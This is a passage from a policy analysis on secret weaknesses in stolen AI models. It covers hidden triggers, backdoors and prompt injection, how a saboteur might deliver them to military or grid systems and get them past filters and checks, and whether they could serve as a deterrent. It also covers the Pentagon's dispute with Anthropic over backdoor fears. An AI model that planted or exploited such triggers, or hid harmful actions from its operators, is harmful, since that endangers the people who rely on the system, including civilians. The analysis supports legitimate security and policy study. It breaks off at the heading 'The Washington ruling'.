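Participants in the competition knew far more about their targets than a saboteur would. They could read the conversation up to where their text went in, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. They could also see the agent's response and revise their attack before submitting it. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the competition's success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own tests, and adds that each repeated attempt gives a real target another chance to notice the attack.

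The developer of the stolen model can't see what instructions the army gave the model, how the command post's software formats a report, or whether it cuts off the end of a long one. The army may also reword reports, filter them or have an officer read every tenth one. The developer could build a dozen imitation command posts from its own copy of the model and choose a trigger that works in most of them. This would improve its chances only to the extent that one of the imitations resembles the real one.

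The saboteur may not be able to tell whether the trigger worked. Suppose the trigger phrase goes into a report of an attack, and the army doesn't move. The model may have hidden the report, an officer may have read it and not believed it, or the commanders may have believed it but stayed still to conceal what they knew. If the army does move, the trigger may still have worked, because the army could have learned of the attack from radar or a spy.

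The saboteur could test the trigger beforehand on something minor, such as a report of a supply convoy that the army would normally send a drone to inspect. If no drone came, that would be weak evidence that the phrase worked. The saboteur would need several such tests to learn much, and each would leave the phrase in the army's records, where a technician might find it.

A trigger that has worked once may fail the next time. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, and many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. This is probably partly because models usually choose their words with some randomness. An army could switch the randomness off for a sorting task, which would make the trigger more consistent, but the saboteur wouldn't know whether it had done so.

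### One command post or a hundred

Some invented numbers show how these difficulties combine. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that the weakness survives the army's retraining, a 0.2 chance that the trigger reaches the model, a 0.3 chance that it gets past the filters and other checks, and a 0.5 chance that the model's mistake changes what the army does. Each figure assumes that the steps before it succeeded. The chance of an effect at one command post is then

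0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.018

or 1.8%. If the army has 100 command posts and each has a separate 1.8% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.982¹⁰⁰, or about 84%.

But the chances would not be independent, because the posts run identical copies of one model. If the army's retraining removed the weakness, it would be gone from every copy. If the posts share only this first step, the chance of at least one failure is 0.6 × (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰), or about 57%. If they also use the same filters, and a trigger passes either all of them or none, the chance falls to 18%. In the extreme case, where one cause decides the outcome at every post, the chance is 1.8%, the same as for a single post.

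| What the 100 posts have in common | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures, if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% | 2.1 |
| Whether the weakness survived | 57% | 3.1 |
| Whether it survived and whether the trigger passes the checks | 18% | 10 |
| Every step | 1.8% | 100 |

The expected number of failures is 1.8 in every row. As the posts have more in common, a failure becomes less likely but affects more posts. A saboteur who wanted to create confusion somewhere in the army would prefer the top row. One who wanted to blind the whole army on the first day of a war would need something close to the bottom row, and would probably achieve nothing. The army can move up the table by using different models at different posts, which would make isolated failures more common and a general collapse less common.

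Published tests also show that attempts on the same kind of system do not succeed or fail independently. In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of its attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 13 did, because some scenarios resisted almost every attempt while others failed repeatedly. Similarly, VentureBeat reports that single attempts on an earlier model, Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer screen without safeguards. At that rate, 200 independent attempts would be almost certain to include a success, but the measured chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%.

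The checks may not be independent of the model either. A second model with a different origin should catch many odd phrases that fool the first, but it may be less useful against prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and tried them on the others. They worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. A hidden instruction that fools a well-defended stolen model will therefore often fool an older domestic model too.

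### Stopping, misreporting and acting wrongly

Once a trigger has worked, the system might stop, misreport what it read or, if the army lets it act by itself, take the wrong action. The saboteur can influence only the model's answer, and the effect of that answer depends on software and people the saboteur has never seen.

If the trigger phrase makes the command post's model answer with a word that isn't one of its three labels, the effect depends on the software that reads the answer. The software might send every such report to an officer, which would draw attention to the warning the trigger was supposed to hide. It might crash, and the officers would go back to sorting by hand. Or it might file the report as irrelevant, which is the only one of these outcomes the saboteur wanted.

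Even if a trigger reliably produces a particular label, the developer can't predict the effect, because it doesn't know which labels the army uses. The army may have the model score reports from one to five, sort them by region, or do something else entirely. A weakness that makes the model underestimate distances would hide an approaching column in a system that reports only distant threats. In a system that calculates how soon an enemy could arrive, the same error would produce a false alarm. A deliberately planted flaw would give the developer more control over the model's answer, but not over how the army uses it.

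How easily an attacker can control a model also depends on the effect the attacker wants. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) hid instructions in synthetic technical documents and tested five models. The average success rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% for GPT-4o, and between 83.8% and 89.7% for three small models with published weights. On Sonnet 5, attacks meant to override its instructions never worked and those meant to suppress information worked 5% of the time, so some other kinds must have worked more often than average. A saboteur might therefore be able to produce some effects but not the ones it wanted.

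Getting the system to act and hiding the act are also partly separate problems. In the competition, about 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action. In about 53% of those cases, the agent's visible answer also met the other conditions, which always included concealment. Harmful actions were much rarer for Claude Opus 4.5, and only about 24% of them came with an answer that met the conditions. If an army's system behaved like Opus 4.5 and a saboteur got it to send a false order, the system's own summary would often reveal the order.

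The three kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart in a grid control room. A power company might use a stolen model to summarise equipment alarms for its operators. If the model visibly stops, the operators can read the alarms themselves, but this is difficult when a storm sets off hundreds at once. If the model leaves out a warning that a line is overloaded, they may do nothing until the line fails. If the model can also switch equipment without an operator, it may cut off a healthy line. Automatic protection that works without the model would prevent some of the damage, but the saboteur might not know how much.

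An accident in Ohio in 2003 shows how dangerous a silent failure can be. On 14 August a programming fault stopped the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a power company, and the operators didn't realise it for more than an hour. Because they saw no alarms, they believed the grid was in order while lines were failing, just as they might have if the software had sent false reports. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The alarm failure was only one of several causes, and no attacker was involved.

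A saboteur that wanted to cut the power to an army base might therefore black out the surrounding region, and couldn't predict for how long. Water pumps and traffic lights would stop, and hospitals would rely on generators. A trigger that confused the operators might do no damage on the day of the attack but cause a blackout weeks later, when bad weather strained the grid.

Civilians would also be at risk if the army used the stolen model to choose targets. *Mind the Gap*, by Khlaaf and colleagues, says that error-prone predictions from Gospel and Lavender, two systems Israel used in Gaza, contributed to a large number of civilian deaths. Those systems weren't built on foundation models, and the paper doesn't suggest that anyone sabotaged them. But if unreliable targeting can kill civilians without sabotage, making it less reliable could kill more. A pattern that makes a model overlook a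 tank might also make it mistake an ambulance for one. The laws of war require an attacker to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and the developer's government would have to do this without knowing what the stolen model was connected to.

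## Whether a secret weakness can be used as a threat

A threat succeeds if it persuades the thief not to steal the model, or not to depend on it, so whoever makes the threat would rather never use the trigger. To be persuaded, the thief has to know about the danger beforehand. A saboteur, who wants the trigger to work, normally tries to keep the thief from knowing.

*Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial makes an opponent expect the act to fail, as when a country arms an ally so that an invader would probably lose. Deterrence by punishment threatens a response, such as economic sanctions, that would leave the opponent worse off even if the act succeeded.

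A threat to hide warnings from the command post is mainly denial, because the army's new system would fail when the army most needs it. It is also partly punishment, because an army that misses a warning may lose a battle it would have won with officers sorting the reports by hand. A threat to black out a city in response to the theft would be only punishment.

Either kind of threat works only if the thief knows what it is not supposed to do and what will happen if it does. The thief must also believe that the other side is able and willing to act. And it must be able to escape the harm by complying, or it has no reason to comply. A trigger has an unusual advantage here. It does nothing to an army that doesn't run the model, so the thief can make itself safe without trusting anyone's promise.

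Abecassis adds that the threatener must be able to tell when the opponent has crossed the line. The developer can't see into the command post, so it could hardly know when to punish the army for using the model. This matters less for denial, because a trigger in an intelligence report affects only a model that has the weakness and reads the report, whether or not the developer knows the model is there.

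### Stealing, building and relying

The thief decides whether to steal the model, whether to build it into a critical system, and whether to rely on that system in a crisis. These decisions may be years apart.

Theft is the hardest of these to deter, because a stolen model is useful even if it never goes near a command post. The thief can have it write software, train another model on its answers, or search it for faults to use against the developer's customers. Let *B* be the value of all the uses that the developer can't sabotage. Let *D* be what the thief gains by building the model into critical systems instead of using the next best one, *L* its loss if an outsider makes those systems fail, and *p* the probability it gives to such a failure. Before subtracting the cost of the theft, the model is worth

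*B* + max(0, *D* − *pL*)

The second term can't fall below zero, because a thief that fears sabotage can leave the model out of its critical systems. However frightening the threat, the theft is still worth *B*, which for a frontier model is probably far more than a spying operation costs. The developer's side would also have to make the threat before the theft, perhaps without knowing who the thief would be. Better server security would do more to prevent theft than such a threat.

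The threat is more likely to influence the decision to build. Suppose the stolen model is worth 10 units more to the army than a domestic one, and successful sabotage would do 500 units of damage. The army should use the stolen model only if it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is below 10/500, or 2%. If the domestic model is much worse and the stolen one is worth 100 units more, the army can accept a risk of up to 20%. The threat therefore works best on a thief that has little need for the model, so China, which has capable models of its own, would be easier to deter than a state with nothing comparable.

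The comparison should count only the extra risk from using the stolen model, since every language model has weaknesses. An army that replaced a stolen American model with one whose weights are published would no longer have to worry about weaknesses the American developer had recorded, but anyone could search the replacement for faults. The army could also keep the stolen model and have officers check more of its work, which would lower the risk of sabotage but also reduce the benefit of having the model.

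By the time of a crisis, the army may have reassigned the officers who used to sort reports by hand. Returning to manual sorting would be slow, and the number of reports would be rising. The army would also have good reason to suspect a trick, because an enemy with no trigger would benefit if the army switched off a working system. A late threat would leave the army little time to find and repair the weakness, but it might also give the army a reason to attack while it still trusted its systems.

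### Why showing a weakness spoils it

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes "clandestine capabilities", which, unlike a new tank, may stop working altogether once the enemy learns about them. A state that conceals such a capability deters nobody with it. If the state claims to have one without proving it, it may not be believed, and proving it helps the enemy find a countermeasure.

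Armies have always had to hide some of their strength, and *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) describes computer attacks as an extreme case. Japan could not use its plan to attack Pearl Harbor as a bargaining threat in 1941, because the United States would have dispersed its fleet. Similarly, any description of a computer attack detailed enough to convince the victim would also help it fix the flaw. The paper notes that Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. Software flaws sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars while secret and were worth almost nothing once public.

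Applied to a stolen model, the argument runs as follows:

1. The thief changes its plans only if it believes that the developer's side can make its system fail.
2. It believes this only if it sees evidence that a bluffer could not produce.
3. That evidence tells the thief enough to repair the weakness.
4. A repaired weakness threatens nothing.

If all four statements are true, the threat is self-defeating, most completely for the weaknesses a saboteur would most want. For example, a phrase of ordinary words that makes the model treat a warning as irrelevant is valuable because nobody would think to look for it. Once the army knows the phrase, a technician can have ordinary software delete it from every report. The developer can safely mention a weakness that everybody already knows, but knowing it gives the developer no special advantage.

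The second statement follows from how a careful thief should weigh a claim. If it starts with some odds that the developer has a working trigger, its new odds are

new odds = old odds × (chance that a capable developer gives this evidence) / (chance that a bluffer does)

Suppose the thief thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer knows of a real weakness, or odds of 1 to 4. If the developer only announces that it knows of one, and a bluffer would be just as likely to say so, the probability stays at 20%. If the developer sends a trigger that works on the thief's own copy, and a bluffer would have had a one in 50 chance of producing one, the odds rise to 50 to 4, or about 93%, but the thief then has the trigger.

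Green and Long describe how the US Navy lost a secret advantage. During the 1960s the navy was very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines, and American leaders kept this secret because they feared the Soviets would build quieter ones. A spy ring then told the Soviets, who took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost. The navy kept its advantage until the Soviets had changed their submarines, but a developer whose trigger was a single phrase might lose its advantage within hours of the phrase becoming known.

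### Staying vague

The easiest way around the problem is to keep the threat vague. A government could announce only that foreign armies should not assume that stolen American models will work in wartime. Gartzke and Lindsay think that "ambiguity does not deter", because threats without detail look just like bluffs.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, take the opposite view. They point out that American generals have suggested a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and that nobody has tested the threat by bringing down the US power grid. The lack of an attack is weak evidence, because a rival may have had no reason to attack. More importantly, the generals are vague about when the United States would retaliate, but everybody knows that it has nuclear weapons. Someone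 who stole an AI model would doubt whether the secret weakness existed. Gartzke and Lindsay make a similar point about American cyber policy, which is ambiguous about how the United States will respond but is backed by the rest of its armed forces.

Reputation can partly substitute for proof. Gartzke and Lindsay think the United States probably gained some deterrence from the exposure of Stuxnet and from Edward Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency, even though it intended neither and both compromised its methods. A vague warning from a government with that record would be more credible than the same warning from a company.

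A vague warning could also be useful even if it deterred no one. Mahnken writes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can reveal part of a capability to make competitors spend money defending against something they only partly understand. An army that responded by having an officer reread every report would be safer from a trigger, but the model would be much less useful to it.

### Giving up one trigger to protect the rest

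A developer with many triggers could give one up as a demonstration and still have the others. It could publish a trigger for the stolen version and let the thief try it in private, so it wouldn't need a way to deliver the trigger to the thief's systems. If the trigger still worked on the thief's retrained copy, the thief would learn that at least one recorded weakness had survived, but the developer still would not know.

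After the developer revealed one trigger, the thief would want to know whether it had more. A developer with only one trigger would normally save it for a war, so revealing one suggests that it has many others. But a developer that cared more about deterrence than sabotage might reveal its only trigger to make the thief believe this. Revealing a second trigger would still not show whether any remained.

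In principle, the developer could show roughly how many working triggers it has by disclosing a random sample. It could first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each of 100 triggers, a code that fixes the text without revealing it. A public lottery would then select five for it to disclose, and the thief could test them without admitting that it had the model. If only half of the 100 worked on the thief's copy, the chance that all five did would be about 2.8%. A thief that saw all five work should therefore expect most of the other 95 to work too.

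This would answer the doubt about numbers but not the other doubts. The five disclosed triggers would show the thief what kind of weakness to train against, and if the other 95 were of the same kind, a single round of retraining might remove most of them. The test also doesn't show that the developer could get a trigger to the model, because the thief typed the triggers in itself. An army confident in its filters could accept that 95 phrases would fool its model and still doubt that any of them would get through. Anyone could also use the five published triggers on the developer's own customers unless the developer had repaired their version first.

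### Showing the effect and hiding the cause

The developer could also let the thief see that its system fails, but not why. Green and Long believe that the United States did something like this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviets learn that the aircraft were hard to detect, while the CIA and the Pentagon fed them misleading information about how the technology worked. In 1988 the CIA said it had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. The story rests partly on the same account by Gus Weiss that describes the Farewell sabotage, and Green and Long hedge it with "apparently" and "allegedly". The Soviets may also have lacked a countermeasure simply because one was hard to build.

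Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of their later work, similarly advises letting others see what a weapon can do while keeping the technical data secret. This advice suits a missile much better than a trigger, because the army's computers keep the report that caused the failure. A technician can feed the report to the model again, deleting one sentence at a time until the answer changes. The Soviets, by contrast, could not rerun an American aircraft's flight past their radar.

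Holmes also warns that a weapon may work less well than expected, or not at all, if its owner has kept it too secret to practise with. The developer can practise only on its own copy, not on the version the army has retrained.

### Weaknesses that are slow to repair

If repairs take long enough, the developer's side can reveal a weakness and still be able to use it. Gartzke and Lindsay allow for this with the example of a device hidden in hardware that is difficult to reach. An attacker could disclose the device during a confrontation because the victim couldn't remove it in time.

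Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, an article about long peacetime rivalries, find that states are more likely to disclose a secret capability if they could replace it with something similar, and if they doubt that the adversary can respond. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. In their earlier essay, Green and Long suggest that this was possibly because the interception was useful but not unique, and the Soviet Air Defence Forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their procedures. By contrast, Washington kept quiet about CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme to disrupt Soviet military communications, known from East German intelligence sources. The Soviets could have fixed the vulnerabilities in their communications fairly easily.

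The command post's phrase is like CANOPY WING. A model's tendency to obey hidden instructions is closer to the Soviet radio procedures, since nobody knows how to remove it completely and there are many ways to exploit it. But the thief can read about these attacks, known as prompt injection, in published research, so a threat based on them hardly depends on who trained the model. An enemy with good testers could make the same threat against an army that had built its own model.

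A stolen model may have a weakness that no filter can remove and only retraining can correct, such as a habit of underrating a certain kind of warning. Retraining a frontier model would take time, and a cautious army would want to test the result before trusting it. If retraining and testing took three weeks and the crisis lasted one, the developer's government could reveal the weakness and still be able to exploit it throughout the crisis. In peacetime, revealing it would achieve very little because the thief would have time to retrain the model.

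### The company has the knowledge and the state makes the threat

The testers' records belong to a company, but only a government can decide to attack a foreign army. A company that tried it alone would take a serious legal risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to deliberately damage other people's computers without authorisation, and it can apply to computers abroad. The Act exempts lawfully authorised intelligence work by US agencies. It is less clear whether a company would be causing damage if it put a phrase in a public document and someone else's model then read it.

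Governments already get some of this knowledge. Under voluntary agreements from August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic give the US government's AI testing institute, now called CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. When government testers examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they used attacks made for that model, so officials have had triggers for a commercial model at least once. Such testing is meant to help the company fix what the testers find. If a thief then took the version from before the fixes, a list of the fixes would identify weaknesses in the stolen copy.

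But this is much less than a government would need. The agreements concern access for testing, not a duty to hand over every fault the company has recorded. Kratsios's memorandum on distillation promised information only from the government to the companies. China, by contrast, has since September 2021 required suppliers of network products to report security vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of discovering them. It is uncertain whether this requirement covers a language model that misreads a phrase. If it does, and an American agency stole a Chinese model, Beijing might already have part of the developer's list of faults.

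Even within one government, the people who know a secret and the people who make threats may never meet. Green and Long describe how the United States divides its most sensitive military programmes into compartments that few officials can enter. In some classified war games, players learn only that a capability exists and will work. One participant called such a capability "magic pixie dust". Information about a stolen model's trigger phrase would have to pass from a company's testers to an intelligence agency, and then to the diplomats who deliver the warning. The more of these people who know the phrase, the more likely it is to leak. But if the diplomats don't know it, they may threaten something it can't do.

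The company's interests also differ from the government's. The company wants to repair its product and reassure its customers, while the government may want it to say nothing about a fault. An engineer who didn't know that anyone was relying on the fault could end the threat by describing it at a conference.

### What the law allows

The UN Charter forbids states from threatening force as well as using it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. Many governments treat a computer attack as force if its effects are comparable to those of a physical attack. Hiding one report in a command post would probably not qualify, but cutting the power to hospitals might. A government that threatened in peacetime to black out a rival's cities might therefore break the law even if it never carried out the threat.

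The theft would not clearly justify such a response. A state that has been legally wronged may take countermeasures, acts that would otherwise be unlawful, to make the wrongdoer stop. These must be proportionate and not involve force. But no general treaty bans peacetime espionage, and governments disagree about when it breaks other rules, so the victim of a theft might struggle to show that it had been legally wronged. Experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, also agreed in 2015 on a voluntary commitment that states should not intentionally damage one another's critical infrastructure in breach of their legal obligations.

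In a war, a command post is a lawful target. A power station can be one too if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, but the attacker still has to weigh the likely harm to civilians. A threat against infrastructure might therefore be lawful in a war, but it is hardest to justify in peacetime, when the thief is still deciding whether to build the model into the grid.

### Sabotage of AI projects as a deterrent

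The best-known proposal to base deterrence on sabotaging AI concerns systems that do not exist yet. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a state that tries to dominate other states by building superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. They expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The sabotage would start covertly and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and eventually wider hostilities.

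Most of the threat in MAIM doesn't depend on secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and that the supply chains for their chips are fragile. Learning that an enemy has missiles doesn't protect a data centre from them. The conflict between revealing and concealing therefore affects only the covert part of MAIM, but it affects all of a threat based on a secret weakness.

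Several critics doubt that sabotage would stop anyone. Abecassis argues in his MIRI essay that a developer could recover from a corrupted training run by returning to an earlier saved copy, so an attack would only cause delay. He notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects and both kept going, though he admits the sample is small. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect deterrence to slow AI progress but not permanently halt it.

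Delay matters more once a system is in use. A laboratory can repeat a month of lost training, but a command post that overlooks a warning for six hours can lose its position even if it later restores its software perfectly. This is the main reason sabotaging a deployed system is a stronger threat than sabotaging training, but it applies only if the saboteur can make the failure happen at the right time.

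Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND also objected that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and reply that the threat can still push a rival towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. The objection is much weaker for the command post, because going without a useful tool, or using a worse one, is a smaller loss than the battle it could lose by defying the threat.

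MAIM also depends on knowing what a rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold thinks this is harder than MAIM's proponents admit (*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, AI Frontiers, 2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. A deployed copy of a stolen model is even harder to observe than a huge training project, which needs buildings that a satellite can photograph. A copy that sorts reports may run on a few racks of computers in a basement.

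*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, objects that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation of nuclear deterrence and that victims may not know who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is a policy of pre-emption, so the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody can identify the saboteur. That answer also applies to the command post, since an army that expects its model to fail in wartime can be deterred without knowing who will cause the failure. But the army must at least suspect sabotage, because if the model misses a warning and the officers blame an ordinary error, they will retrain it and go on using it.

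Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a MAIM-style threat would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Likewise, if an army filtered the inputs to its model and checked the model's work, its opponent would be left with ordinary weapons, and the developer's knowledge of the model's weakness would not help in using them.

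Deterring theft might also make war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If they are right, a convincing threat to make every stolen model fail would take away one of such a state's less violent ways to keep up.

Some researchers at RAND would rely on resilience instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces, without trying to restrict the pace of AI development. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. For a stolen model, the equivalent would be making the developer's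 own side less vulnerable to whatever the thief built with it. This is also deterrence by denial, but a government can show much of it in public, because knowing that a grid has backup controls or that a base has spare communication lines would not enable an opponent to remove them.

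## Suspicion of a stolen model as a reason not to use it

A thief may keep a stolen model out of its command posts even if nobody has threatened it. It can test its copy for months and still not be sure that it has found every weakness the original developer could exploit. If it worries enough about what it missed, it will use something else. This kind of deterrence doesn't require the developer's side to prove that a secret weakness exists, which is hard to do without giving the weakness away. It can work even if the developer's side has no working trigger.

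The thief can suspect a planted flaw whether or not anyone planted one. An intelligence service that knows the CIA passed flawed turbines to the Soviet Union in the Farewell operation might distrust a theft that seemed too easy.

### How much doubt is enough

Let *V* be how much more the stolen model is worth to the army than its next-best model, *L* what the army would lose if sabotage succeeded in a crisis, and *p* the probability it gives to such sabotage. If sabotage would also wipe out the model's extra value, the army's expected gain from using the model is

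(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*

which is above zero only if

*p* < *V*/(*V* + *L*)

If *V* is 1 and *L* is 9, the limit is 10%. An army that put the chance of sabotage at 15% should not use the model, even though it would think sabotage unlikely. If the army would have gotten most of the extra value before the sabotage happened, the limit is closer to *V*/*L*. The difference is small when *L* is much larger than *V*. If *V* is 10 and *L* is 500, the two formulas give 1.96% and 2%.

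*p* is the probability that every step happens, from the weakness surviving the army's retraining to the army acting on the model's mistake. In the illustration of a single command post, *p* was 1.8%, so an army with a limit of 10% would use the model. But if one trigger could blind a hundred posts at once, the loss might be 99 instead of 9, and the limit would fall to 1%.

The limit also depends on what the army uses the model for and what it could use instead, as these invented values show.

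| Use of the stolen model | *V* | *L* | Highest acceptable chance of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting intelligence reports | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Sorting, with officers rereading every report marked irrelevant | 0.6 | 2 | 23% |
| Translating foreign newspapers | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Sorting, when a domestic model is almost as good | 0.2 | 9 | 2% |
| Sorting, when the domestic models are poor | 4 | 9 | 31% |

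Thieves who distrusted a stolen model would probably restrict it to unimportant work before they stopped using it altogether. An army, for example, might let the model translate newspapers but keep it away from warnings of an attack.

The developer's government could face a conflict between holding back a rival's AI industry and discouraging the rival from using a stolen model. If export controls make the rival's next-best model worse, the rival has more reason to use the stolen one despite its doubts.

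The answer may also change when a crisis begins. Suppose the army thinks there is a 20% chance of a crisis while it has the model, and a 30% chance that sabotage would succeed during a crisis. In peacetime the overall risk is 6%, below the limit of 10%. Once a crisis has started, the risk is 30%, and the army should stop using the model unless the crisis has made it about four times as valuable.

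### What a clean test is worth

Testing can reduce the army's doubt, but only as far as the test would have found the weakness. Let *d* be the chance that a test finds a weakness the enemy could successfully use, if there is one. If the test finds nothing and never raises false alarms, the chance of sabotage falls from *p* to

*p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*)

Suppose the army puts the risk of such a weakness at 20% before testing, and its test would find the weakness half the time when there is one. Out of 100 similar cases, 20 would have the weakness and 80 would not. The test would find nothing in 10 of the 20 and in all of the 80, so the risk after a clean result is 10/90, or about 11%, which is still just over the limit. If the test would find the weakness 60% of the time, the risk would fall to about 9%, and the army could use the model.

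If the army's scan caught the weaknesses the developer might use as reliably as Microsoft's scanner caught poisoned models (36 of 41), a clean result would lower the risk from 20% to about 3%. If the scan missed all of them, as a released scanner did when the trigger was a task, the risk would stay at 20%. The army would not know which figure to believe. Neither experiment tested for weaknesses that nobody had planted.

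Even the starting figure of 20% would be a guess, because there is no record of attacks on stolen models to estimate it from. People in the thief's government would also have different reasons to guess high or low. The intelligence service that stole the model would want it used, while an officer who approved it for a command post would be held responsible for a disaster.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

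The best-documented case of a military saying it feared a model's maker involves a model it was paying for. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes their dispute. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop those restrictions.

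On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that his department would designate the company a supply chain risk, and he made the designation formal on 3 March. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

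The technical case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change how it behaved during a military operation. He described the model as a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also warned of "drift", meaning that the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. On 5 March the Department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks.

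The Department could test Claude's behaviour but could not see everything the model might do, and it said it no longer trusted the people who had trained Claude. A thief could reason about a stolen model in much the same way.

A gradual removal over 180 days can be consistent with the *V*/(*V* + *L*) rule, though it might also suggest that the Department didn't believe its own warning. Where the Department had no replacement ready, its alternative was to do without a model, so keeping Claude for a few months was worth more. That extra value would shrink as other companies' models came in.

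Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic went to two courts. It challenged the designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 in the federal appeals court in Washington and the one under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in California, and explained in its Washington brief that the two designations were separate (Anthropic, 2026).

### The California ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then neither side disputed that the company could not access Claude once the Department had deployed it. Anthropic couldn't see the Department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and a deployed model did not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the Department and its cloud providers would test before approving. Michael's fear of interference during an operation therefore had no technical basis.

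The government changed its argument as the case went on. Michael said in a declaration of 17 March that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or cut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version, one with a planted flaw. They told the court that access to the deployed model was not the Department's "true concern".

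Lin didn't find this persuasive either. The Department tested each new version with prompts that resembled its real work and compared the answers with earlier baselines and people's answers. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a flaw, and it did not claim that its audit of the Anthropic software already in use had found any tampering.

Although the government produced no evidence, the tests may still not work, because prompts modelled on ordinary work will probably not trigger a flaw that responds only to a secret phrase. According to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), government lawyers argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Department to evaluate as it would hardware. This description is reasonable, but it applies to every large model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier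 than any other black-box model.

That left only the Department's distrust of Anthropic, and the district court doubted that the Department really feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. On 4 March, two days after writing his memorandum, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public.

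Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case, has a point about planning, because a commander needs to know beforehand what a system will do. But a supplier that openly forbids some uses poses a different problem from one that secretly makes the system fail.

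The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

### The Washington ruling

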